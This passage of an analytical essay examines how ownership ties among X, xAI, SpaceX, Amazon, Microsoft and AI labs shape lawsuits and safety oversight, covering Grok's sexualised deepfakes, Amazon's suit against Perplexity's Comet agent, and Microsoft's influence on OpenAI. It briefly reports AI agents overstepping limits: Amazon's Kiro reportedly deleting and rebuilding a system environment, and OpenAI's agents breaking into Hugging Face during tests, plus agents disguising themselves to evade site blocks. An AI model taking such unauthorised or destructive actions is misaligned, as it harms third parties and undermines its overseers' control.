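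The penalties are hard to predict. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia up to $2,500, but Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission and unfair practice as a violation, rather than each image. X's safety team responded that users had deliberately got around its safeguards and that it had since tightened them. SpaceX may also argue that it did not own X or xAI when the worst abuse took place, and US courts don't usually hold a parent company liable just because it owns the company at fault.

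Virginia's attorney general said he was acting for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*). An independent X might have made a similar complaint, that another company's AI was abusing its users and driving them away.

### Victims in court

Three plaintiffs using the name Jane Doe, two of them minors, filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against two xAI companies in March. Two more joined in July, including a minor who says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11. The plaintiffs also added Stability AI, which developed an older image model, as a defendant, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026).

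xAI has fought hard over procedure. In a case that women brought over sexual deepfakes, it tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. The judge refused because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported. In September, xAI also failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over Grok images of her in January, xAI sued her back in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case there.

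In July, xAI also sued a user it accused of using Grok to make illegal images, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes. The lawsuit might deter some abusers, but it also supports the defence that users are at fault, not the product.

A case from November 18 concerns how X handled a report of Grok's images. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, says Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, some with her hijab removed, under a photo she had shared. She reported them around January 2. According to her complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), X did not immediately take the images down but hid them from her, while everyone else could still see them. X has yet to answer this in court. If the allegation is true, a victim could easily have thought that X had removed the images.

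Shared ownership may help these plaintiffs. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects a website from liability for what other people post on it. If X had only hosted images that users made with another company's tool, it would have had a strong defence. But Grok made these images and posted them from its own account, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company created the content itself. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI output.

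### Did one owner fix the fault faster?

A company that owns both the platform and the lab should be able to fix a problem like this quickly, because it can change the model, delete the posts and suspend the users without negotiating with anybody.

| Date | Pressure from outside | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | Fifteen groups ask authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool | No known restriction in response |
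| Late December 2025 | | Adds the image editor to X |
| January 5, 2026 | Ofcom contacts X, and the consumer groups renew their request | |
| January 9 | | Limits some image features on X to paying users |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| January 14 | California announces an investigation | Says it has stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothes |

The first restriction came 11 days after launch and the second came 16 days after launch, counting from the December 29 date given in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. At the average rate the CCDH found, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. Neither restriction fully worked. Virginia says people could still make abusive images after the first, and Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after the second.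 When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts.

The August warning makes the company's record look worse, because xAI knew that people were worried about sexual images before X put an editor next to hundreds of millions of users' photos. The groups had not warned about exactly the same feature, however. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) notes that at the time of the warning, Grok Imagine was part of a separate app that made it harder to use photos of real people.

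Sixteen days is still much faster than a court. Even Ofcom's case was undecided after nearly 11 months. Single ownership made quick action possible, but X seems to have lacked the motive until governments began to threaten it, and its owner may have seen a benefit in the attention. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, so few employees were responsible for raising objections.

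By comparison, OpenAI retreated over Sora 2 three days after the launch, following complaints from people outside the company. The retreat was only a promise at that point, and copyright owners with large legal departments are a bigger threat to a company than strangers on X. Still, OpenAI responded faster to the threat of a lawsuit than X did under common ownership with a lab.

### What separates the two platforms

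Google's silence about OpenAI may have been sensible, but it was a choice, and Google could still object to the next lab that copies YouTube videos. X didn't have that choice with Grok, because suspending it would have meant shutting down its own parent company's product. If an outside company's bot had flooded X with these images, X could have suspended the account that day under its existing rules against non-consensual nudity, and perhaps sued the bot's owner.

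The two groups of users also have different legal claims. YouTube creators can seek fixed damages, which attracts lawyers willing to bring a class action. A woman whose photo Grok alters may not own the copyright in it, which usually belongs to whoever took the picture. She has to rely on privacy, product safety or consumer law, often while trying to keep her name secret. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces that duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores a request.

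## Amazon, a shareholder in two labs that sued another AI company

Amazon owns parts of Anthropic and OpenAI, and has no known stake in Google, Meta or Perplexity. All five have made software that can read or shop on Amazon's website, mostly against Amazon's wishes, so outsiders can compare how Amazon treats AI developers it partly owns with how it treats the others. Amazon has sued only Perplexity, a start-up best known for its AI search engine. But it also shut out Anthropic's software while it was one of Anthropic's main investors, and it has not sued Meta, which it accuses of behaving much as Perplexity did.

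### How a shopping agent can hurt a shop

A shopping agent is an AI program that finds and compares products for someone and can buy them. Sellers pay Amazon to show shoppers their products, but an agent can skip the adverts. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue. Amazon's executives also fear that agents will weaken its relationship with customers. Someone who asks an agent for batteries may not care which shop sends them, and the agent's maker could start sending users to other shops.

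The security of customers' accounts is another worry. To buy something, an agent has to use the customer's account, where it may see addresses and past orders. If the agent's maker stores passwords carelessly, customers may blame Amazon for any theft that follows.

Amazon can't sue over unseen adverts, but the law may let it keep intruders out of its computers, so its lawsuit is about access, whatever its main motive was. FindLaw reported that Perplexity argued Amazon cared more about advertising than security, while Amazon said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience". Herrera's sources lend Perplexity's version some support, describing advertising as one of two major issues in Amazon's later talks with Meta.

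### The case against Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that such products were not allowed to access its site, and it repeated this afterwards.

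A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. A string that revealed Perplexity's AI agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity decided not to use one. Amazon detected and blocked the agent anyway, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to regain access.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 502 of California's Penal Code, the same two laws that Hugging Face could use against OpenAI. In its complaint, Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued.

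Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on March 9, 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

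On August 4 the appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal statute punishes a person who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's machine and never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the judges resolved any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary Comet users to prosecution.

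The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. This is probably discouraging for smaller companies, since few could collect better evidence than Amazon did.

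Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and no injunction now bars Comet from Amazon. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

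The August ruling leaves room for both of Amazon's new arguments. The judges decided only on the evidence before them, and they noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. But those terms bind Amazon's customers, whom Amazon would not want to sue. To win damages from Perplexity for breach of contract, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity itself accepted the terms. Otherwise it would need a related claim, such as that Perplexity caused customers to break them.

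### What Amazon risked by suing

Amazon was asking for a rule that could also have limited shopping agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, so winning might have lowered the value of its shares in those labs. When Amazon sued, it had a large investment in Anthropic but none yet in OpenAI.

A rough calculation suggests why Amazon's stakes in AI labs didn't stop it from suing. If agents would otherwise cost Amazon 5% of its advertising revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion a year. Amazon now owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so winning the suit would have to reduce Anthropic's value by more than $23 billion for Amazon's stake to lose that much. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, but it would recur every year. A company that owns part of a lab has much less reason for restraint when AI harms its main business.

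Winning also carried some risk for Amazon. It was testing "Buy For Me", an agent that buys products from other websites for Amazon's customers, and other shops could have used Amazon's victory to challenge that agent.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, personally invested in Perplexity in January 2024. His stake did not prevent the lawsuit, but this is weak evidence about whether ownership deters such suits. Bezos no longer ran Amazon day to day, and his Amazon shares were worth far more than any stake he could have held in Perplexity, so his financial interest lay in protecting Amazon's store.

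Trade bodies for retailers, news publishers and airlines filed amicus briefs in the appeal, as did civil liberties groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, although all three build agents that the ruling could affect. A lab may hesitate to oppose its own shareholder and cloud supplier in court, so ownership could discourage both labs and shareholders from filing lawsuits or briefs against each other. But Google, which had less reason to fear Amazon, also filed no brief, and large companies often leave such arguments to others.

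The ruling may also matter for Hugging Face. If the person who directs an agent is the one who "accesses" a computer, then OpenAI looks more exposed than Perplexity, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, without instructions from a customer. But the judges' narrow reading of the statute would help OpenAI.

### Amazon shut out the labs it had invested in

| Company | Tie to Amazon at the time | What Amazon did | Did the software identify itself? |
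|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon had invested since 2023 | Told Claude's crawlers to stay out by about July 2025 | Yes, the crawlers use their own names |
| Google | No known stake | Cut off its shopping agent, Project Mariner, in mid-2025, then blocked more crawlers in August | Yes for crawlers |
| OpenAI | Cloud customer; Amazon invested in February 2026 | Blocked its training crawler by autumn 2025 and two more crawlers that November | Yes for crawlers |
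| Perplexity | Cloud customer; Bezos had invested personally | Warnings and a block, then a suit on November 4, 2025 | Not as an AI agent |
| Meta | Business partner | Blocked its Muse agent on September 20, 2026, then began talks | No, according to Amazon |

Many of these blocks are entries in robots.txt, a public file where a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Most of those listed are crawlers, programs that copy web pages for training AI or answering questions. The file can't enforce anything, so a block works only if the crawler's operator identifies it truthfully and complies.

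Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported in August 2025 that Amazon had restricted crawlers from Claude, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner at least a month earlier. Amazon had by then been financing Anthropic, Claude's developer, for almost two years, but it still restricted Anthropic along with Google, a competitor, and Perplexity, which it would soon sue. Amazon's product pages then stopped appearing in answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity (EMARKETER's *Amazon–Google rivalry heats up as Amazon reins in AI agents*).

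With OpenAI, the order was reversed, and Amazon blocked its software before buying shares. In early November 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud. Later that month, Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reported that Amazon had also blocked the crawlers ChatGPT uses to search the web and look up live pages. The cloud contract didn't give OpenAI access to Amazon's store either.

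In February 2026, Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI and a plan to expand the cloud contract by another $100 billion. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculated that the partners would join ChatGPT's shopping features to Amazon's. Amazon's public position on outside shopping agents barely changed. Earlier that month its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told shareholders that many customers would prefer a retailer's own agent (Retail Brew's *Amazon CEO says shoppers will choose retailers over third-party AI platforms* (2026)). In October he still called the experience with outside agents "not great". The Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026) reported in November that Amazon had closed direct ordering to outside agents but had not ruled out letting them return.

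EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy* reported that Amazon did start buying adverts in ChatGPT after the investment. The adverts bring ChatGPT's users to Amazon's website, where Amazon controls what they see, so buying them fits Amazon's general policy and is not much of a concession to OpenAI. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) said in September that Amazon was also working to block OpenAI's and Google's agents, but gave no source.

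### Did the agents say who they were?

The main rival explanation for the lawsuit is that Perplexity hid its agent and the labs did not hide theirs. An online store can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so it needs a court mainly when the agent is disguised or keeps coming back.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fits this explanation. It runs a browser on OpenAI's computers and signs its requests so that websites can recognise them. Schwartz's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon* found that neither could complete the task. If Amazon can stop an agent this easily, it has little reason to sue, whether or not it owns shares in the agent's maker.

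OpenAI's Atlas is a closer match for Comet. It is also a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI released it two weeks before Amazon sued Perplexity. If Atlas had shopped on Amazon in disguise after a warning, Amazon would have been tolerating the same conduct it sued Perplexity for. Even then, the $38 billion cloud contract would explain this better than ownership, because Amazon didn't yet own any of OpenAI.

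Crawlers are also an imperfect comparison for Comet, because reading a public product page is much less intrusive than buying something from inside a customer's account. The robots.txt entries show that Amazon was willing to refuse a lab it had invested in, but not how it would have responded if that lab had ignored the refusal.

The Perplexity case produced a public description of how Comet works and a ruling that other companies can use or argue against. Amazon's robots.txt entries, by contrast, did not help smaller shops with the same problem.

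### Meta got a block and a negotiation

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can shop and make bookings. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20, Muse users began seeing a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment details.

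Amazon's objections to Comet and Muse are very similar, and it has no known stake in Meta, yet there is no public sign that it has sued Meta. Its anti-hacking claim might be stronger over Muse than over Comet, because Muse runs on Meta's computers, according to TechSpot. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, which was important to the appeals court's reasoning. A judge could still decide that the customer is the one using Muse.

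By late November, Amazon and Meta were discussing how to connect Muse to Amazon's shop. Jassy said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Meta has something to offer, since more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, and Constantin notes that the two companies are already business partners. Perplexity had much less to offer. Patent litigation shows a similar pattern.

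Amazon's notice also reached users of Grok Bot, SpaceX's agent. One posted a screenshot on October 15, and Musk suggested shopping elsewhere (字母榜 (2026), in *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲*).

### Who took the blame for the Kiro outage

Amazon also makes AI agents, and one of them may have damaged Amazon's own systems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that part of Amazon's cloud had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. The outage was limited to one region of China and to a service that customers use to track their spending.

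Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Kiro ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, so blaming the AI would have reflected badly on both Amazon's product and a lab it partly owned.

In court, Amazon had argued that Comet's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers directed them, even though a customer had given the order. After the outage, it blamed the engineer using the agent. Both positions can be right, because a lawsuit about permission to enter a website is different from an internal mistake, and the engineer may have had too much access. The outage is evidence only of how an owner assigns blame in public. Amazon would probably have defended Kiro the same way even if it had owned no part of Anthropic.

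### How good is the comparison?

Amazon had a plausible legal claim against Perplexity, at least until August 2026. Any claim against Anthropic or OpenAI is much less obvious, because neither is known to have kept shopping in disguise after Amazon told it to stop. That difference alone could explain why Amazon hasn't sued them.

Amazon's treatment of companies it hasn't invested in also counts against the ownership explanation. If Amazon were sparing labs because it held their shares, it should have been harsher on Meta and Google, but it used blocks against them, as it did against the labs. The dates also don't show that investing changed Amazon's behavior. Amazon restricted Claude long after it first invested in Anthropic, and its public attitude to outside agents stayed much the same after it invested in OpenAI.

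By November 2025, Walmart, Etsy and Target had all agreed to offer shopping through ChatGPT, though none has a known stake in OpenAI. Amazon, which was about to become an OpenAI shareholder, was the most hostile of the big American retailers to other companies' shopping agents. Its size explains this better than its investments do. Amazon takes nearly 40% of US online spending and has its own shopping agents, so it has less to gain from anyone else's.

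This is fairly strong evidence that owning part of a lab does not make Amazon give that lab access to its shop. The evidence on whether ownership affects whom Amazon sues is much weaker, because Amazon has brought only one lawsuit and the defendant behaved differently from the labs Amazon partly owns. It would be a better test if one of those labs ignored a clear refusal. OpenAI could provide that test, since it launched Dots, a rival to Muse, on September 29. If Dots shopped on Amazon while hiding its identity and Amazon did nothing, Amazon's stake in OpenAI would be a more plausible reason, though Amazon would also have $138 billion of cloud contracts to protect.

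## Microsoft, and what a large shareholder can do from inside

The best reply to worries about litigation restraint is that a large owner's executives can call the lab's chief executive instead of going to court. Microsoft is the obvious test case. It owns about 27% of OpenAI, has worked with it since 2016, and would probably lose more than any other outside company if OpenAI failed badly. Much of the two companies' private correspondence is also public, because OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued them both and his lawyers filed it as evidence. The messages show that Microsoft could influence OpenAI a great deal, but show little sign that it used this influence to make OpenAI more careful.

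### How OpenAI's failures reach Microsoft

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and sells access to them through its Azure cloud. If a model leaks private data or gives dangerous advice, Microsoft may well be the company with an angry customer.

Microsoft has also promised to indemnify its customers against copyright claims. In September 2023 it said that if someone sued a business customer for infringement over a Copilot's output, Microsoft would defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement. Two months later it extended the promise to businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models in Azure. The promise covers only customers who keep the built-in safety filters on and don't try to produce infringing material.

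The indemnity gives Microsoft a good reason to prevent infringing output, and its conditions push thousands of businesses to use filters. But it covers only copyright, so it gives Microsoft no similar reason to stop an agent from breaking into a stranger's servers.

Plaintiffs who sue OpenAI often sue Microsoft too, as the New York Times did in 2023. Suppose a court orders the two companies to pay $1 billion and they split it equally. Microsoft would pay $500 million directly and bear another $135 million through its 27% stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI were the only defendant and owed the full $1 billion, Microsoft would bear $270 million.

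As a co-defendant, Microsoft also has to be careful about what it says. If one of its executives wrote an email calling OpenAI reckless, a plaintiff could use it against both companies. Co-defendants often agree to share legal strategy in confidence, which gives them another reason to take the same position. Microsoft could try to blame OpenAI alone, but its own products use the same models, so a ruling against those models would hurt Microsoft too. In the Times case, it defended the technology by comparing language models to the video recorder, which Hollywood once tried to stop in court.

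Musk's lawsuit put Microsoft in the same position. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission and that Microsoft had helped them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft could be liable only if there had been a breach, so it needed OpenAI to win. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal.

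If an owner reviews a lab's models, people harmed by them can argue that the owner shares liability. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an owner not to review a lab's models too closely.

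### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft's most direct power over safety came from the Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set its procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each product itself.

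Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that safety procedures like the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. His main example was a new version of the Bing search engine that Microsoft quietly tested in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out.

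Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this and said the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. A later version, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says he "initially denied" the claims, which suggests Microsoft changed its account. Fortune (2023) had already found that people in India seemed to have used Bing's erratic chatbot months before it became famous, including one who complained in November 2022. That fits Kokotajlo's timing but doesn't prove which model they were using.

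The use of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which covered the testimony in Musk's case.

If Kokotajlo's account is right, the owner bypassed the safety check and the lab's directors objected. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI also warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because it might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. Within days, the chatbot told a Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations, which shows that it could correct its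 own product once the problem was public.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to hurry. It hoped the chatbot would help Bing take users from Google, and it was also pushing OpenAI to earn money. In 2022, Altman told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see $100 million in revenue before making their next investment, according to court documents examined by GeekWire. A shareholder that sells a lab's models may want them released sooner than the lab does.

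Microsoft said in 2023 that the joint board reviewed models before release. The timing of that review matters more now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during internal tests, because a review before release could have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

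Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could offer OpenAI's employees jobs and computing power. Over the weekend its lawyers prepared a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI ("Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), which could hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, enough to replace the shares OpenAI had promised its staff. The offer made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

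California Insider reported from the Musk trial that the directors' complaints included dishonesty and concerns about safety protocols. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get a straight answer from them and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He feared OpenAI's staff would leave together for a competitor.

While negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, according to GeekWire. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella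 replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

Nadella also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. Formally, the board could have, but Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with" the final list, which suggests that the company's opinion mattered.

Microsoft thus helped reverse a decision the directors had made partly for safety reasons. This doesn't show that Microsoft knowingly put profit first, because the directors had explained so little that it could hardly judge their concerns. There was also a safety argument for keeping OpenAI together, since its researchers might otherwise have gone to less careful companies. But Nadella explained Microsoft's actions in terms of stability and competition.

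Microsoft got its observer seat on OpenAI's board at the end of that month, as The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* reported. The observer could have learned about safety problems early and raised them with the directors, but there is no public record of this. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that giving up the seat removed a potential problem with competition regulators. Their concern about Microsoft's control may therefore have deprived the company of one of its better chances to supervise OpenAI.

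### What Microsoft got for its consent

Microsoft's strongest formal power came from its first investment, in 2019. OpenAI's partnership agreement required investors' approval for major decisions, including changes to the company's structure, mergers and payments to partners. Each investor's vote was weighted by how much it had invested, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money, so it had an effective veto.

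In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with a stated public purpose. This recapitalisation also replaced investors' capped profits with ordinary shares. Microsoft could have withheld its consent until OpenAI agreed to stricter safety rules, but the published terms mostly cover technology, money and cloud computing. The two companies changed many of these terms again six months later.

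| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No longer affects payments |
| Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total limit |
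| Cloud computing | Microsoft could bid first for new work | OpenAI buys another $250 billion from Azure, and Microsoft loses the right to bid first | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |

The expert panel was mainly a way to settle a commercial question, although it sounds like a safety measure. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its early agreements with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI required systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion in profit (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

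Under the October terms, OpenAI could no longer make that decision alone. OpenAI (2025) announced that independent experts would verify any declaration. Their finding would affect Microsoft's payments, its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods. The announcement gave them no say over whether a model was safe to release.

The old clause may have been better for safety in one respect, because it let a non-profit board keep OpenAI's most powerful systems away from a company that wanted to sell them. Microsoft's new rights included those systems "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement didn't define. But OpenAI also had a financial interest in declaring AGI early, so an independent check on its claims was reasonable.

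Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on its "technology progress". Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The payments still give Microsoft a reason to dislike delays. If OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons and lost $1 billion in sales, Microsoft would lose $200 million in payments, plus any lost cloud revenue. The incentive is weaker if OpenAI is certain to reach the limit on total payments before 2030, since a delay would then only postpone the money.

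The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also have obstructed the recapitalisation, and they did ask for safety conditions. OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent would keep the authority to stop a model's release. Microsoft may have supported these conditions in private, but the public officials who secured them as formal commitments held no shares in OpenAI.

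### Two disputes that came close to litigation

OpenAI made the first threat. In June 2025, while OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating the recapitalisation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, and had considered asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. The companies disagreed about how much of the new corporation Microsoft would own and whether Microsoft should get the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI wanted to buy and that competed with Microsoft's coding assistant.

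OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and the October agreement settled the larger dispute. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described weeks of speculation beforehand that the partnership was fraying.

In March 2026, Microsoft considered suing over Amazon's new right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent product. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft believed its own contract required all access to OpenAI's models to go through Azure.

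Much of the argument was about the word "stateless." Microsoft pointed to a recent joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models, according to *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026). A stateless service handles each request without remembering earlier ones, but agents usually need to keep track of their work. Microsoft never sued, and the April agreement in effect approved Amazon's role (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

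As far as anyone has reported, neither dispute was about safety. But the second is evidence about litigation restraint, because Microsoft threatened to sue OpenAI despite owning 27% of it. *L* in the earlier formula was probably small, since a ruling on one cloud contract wouldn't have encouraged authors or hacking victims to sue. Microsoft could also have won business back from Amazon. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its investment in OpenAI.

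Microsoft's contract gave it a possible claim about cloud computing. No known term would let it sue OpenAI for testing agents carelessly, and the agents attacked another company. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Microsoft cares enough to sue over cloud computing but not over safety.

### What Microsoft did after the agent incidents

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, discussed the incident with the Financial Times. He called it an important lesson and a warning sign, and said more powerful models would require more precaution, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件* (2026). This was open but fairly mild criticism of a company that Microsoft partly owned.

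The criticism came just after Microsoft released its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Microsoft said that the model, combined with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, beat the best security products of Anthropic and OpenAI on an important test. Suleyman said the combination cost half as much to run as OpenAI's models alone. Microsoft also joined the security alliance that Nvidia launched after the break-in.

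Nadella went further in October, arguing in a post on X that companies should treat every advanced model as a possible insider threat, as they would a powerful employee who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nadella's seven principles. Under these principles, a company should limit what a model can reach, keep tamper-proof records of its actions, and be able to shut it down in the middle of a task. Auditors shouldn't rely on the model they are checking. When something goes wrong, the company should quickly tell the people affected.

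These are sensible rules, and if enough of Microsoft's customers insisted on them, labs would have to build models that work under tighter control. That would also protect many people outside Microsoft's business. The principle of not depending on a single model also helps Microsoft commercially, since it sells models from several developers.

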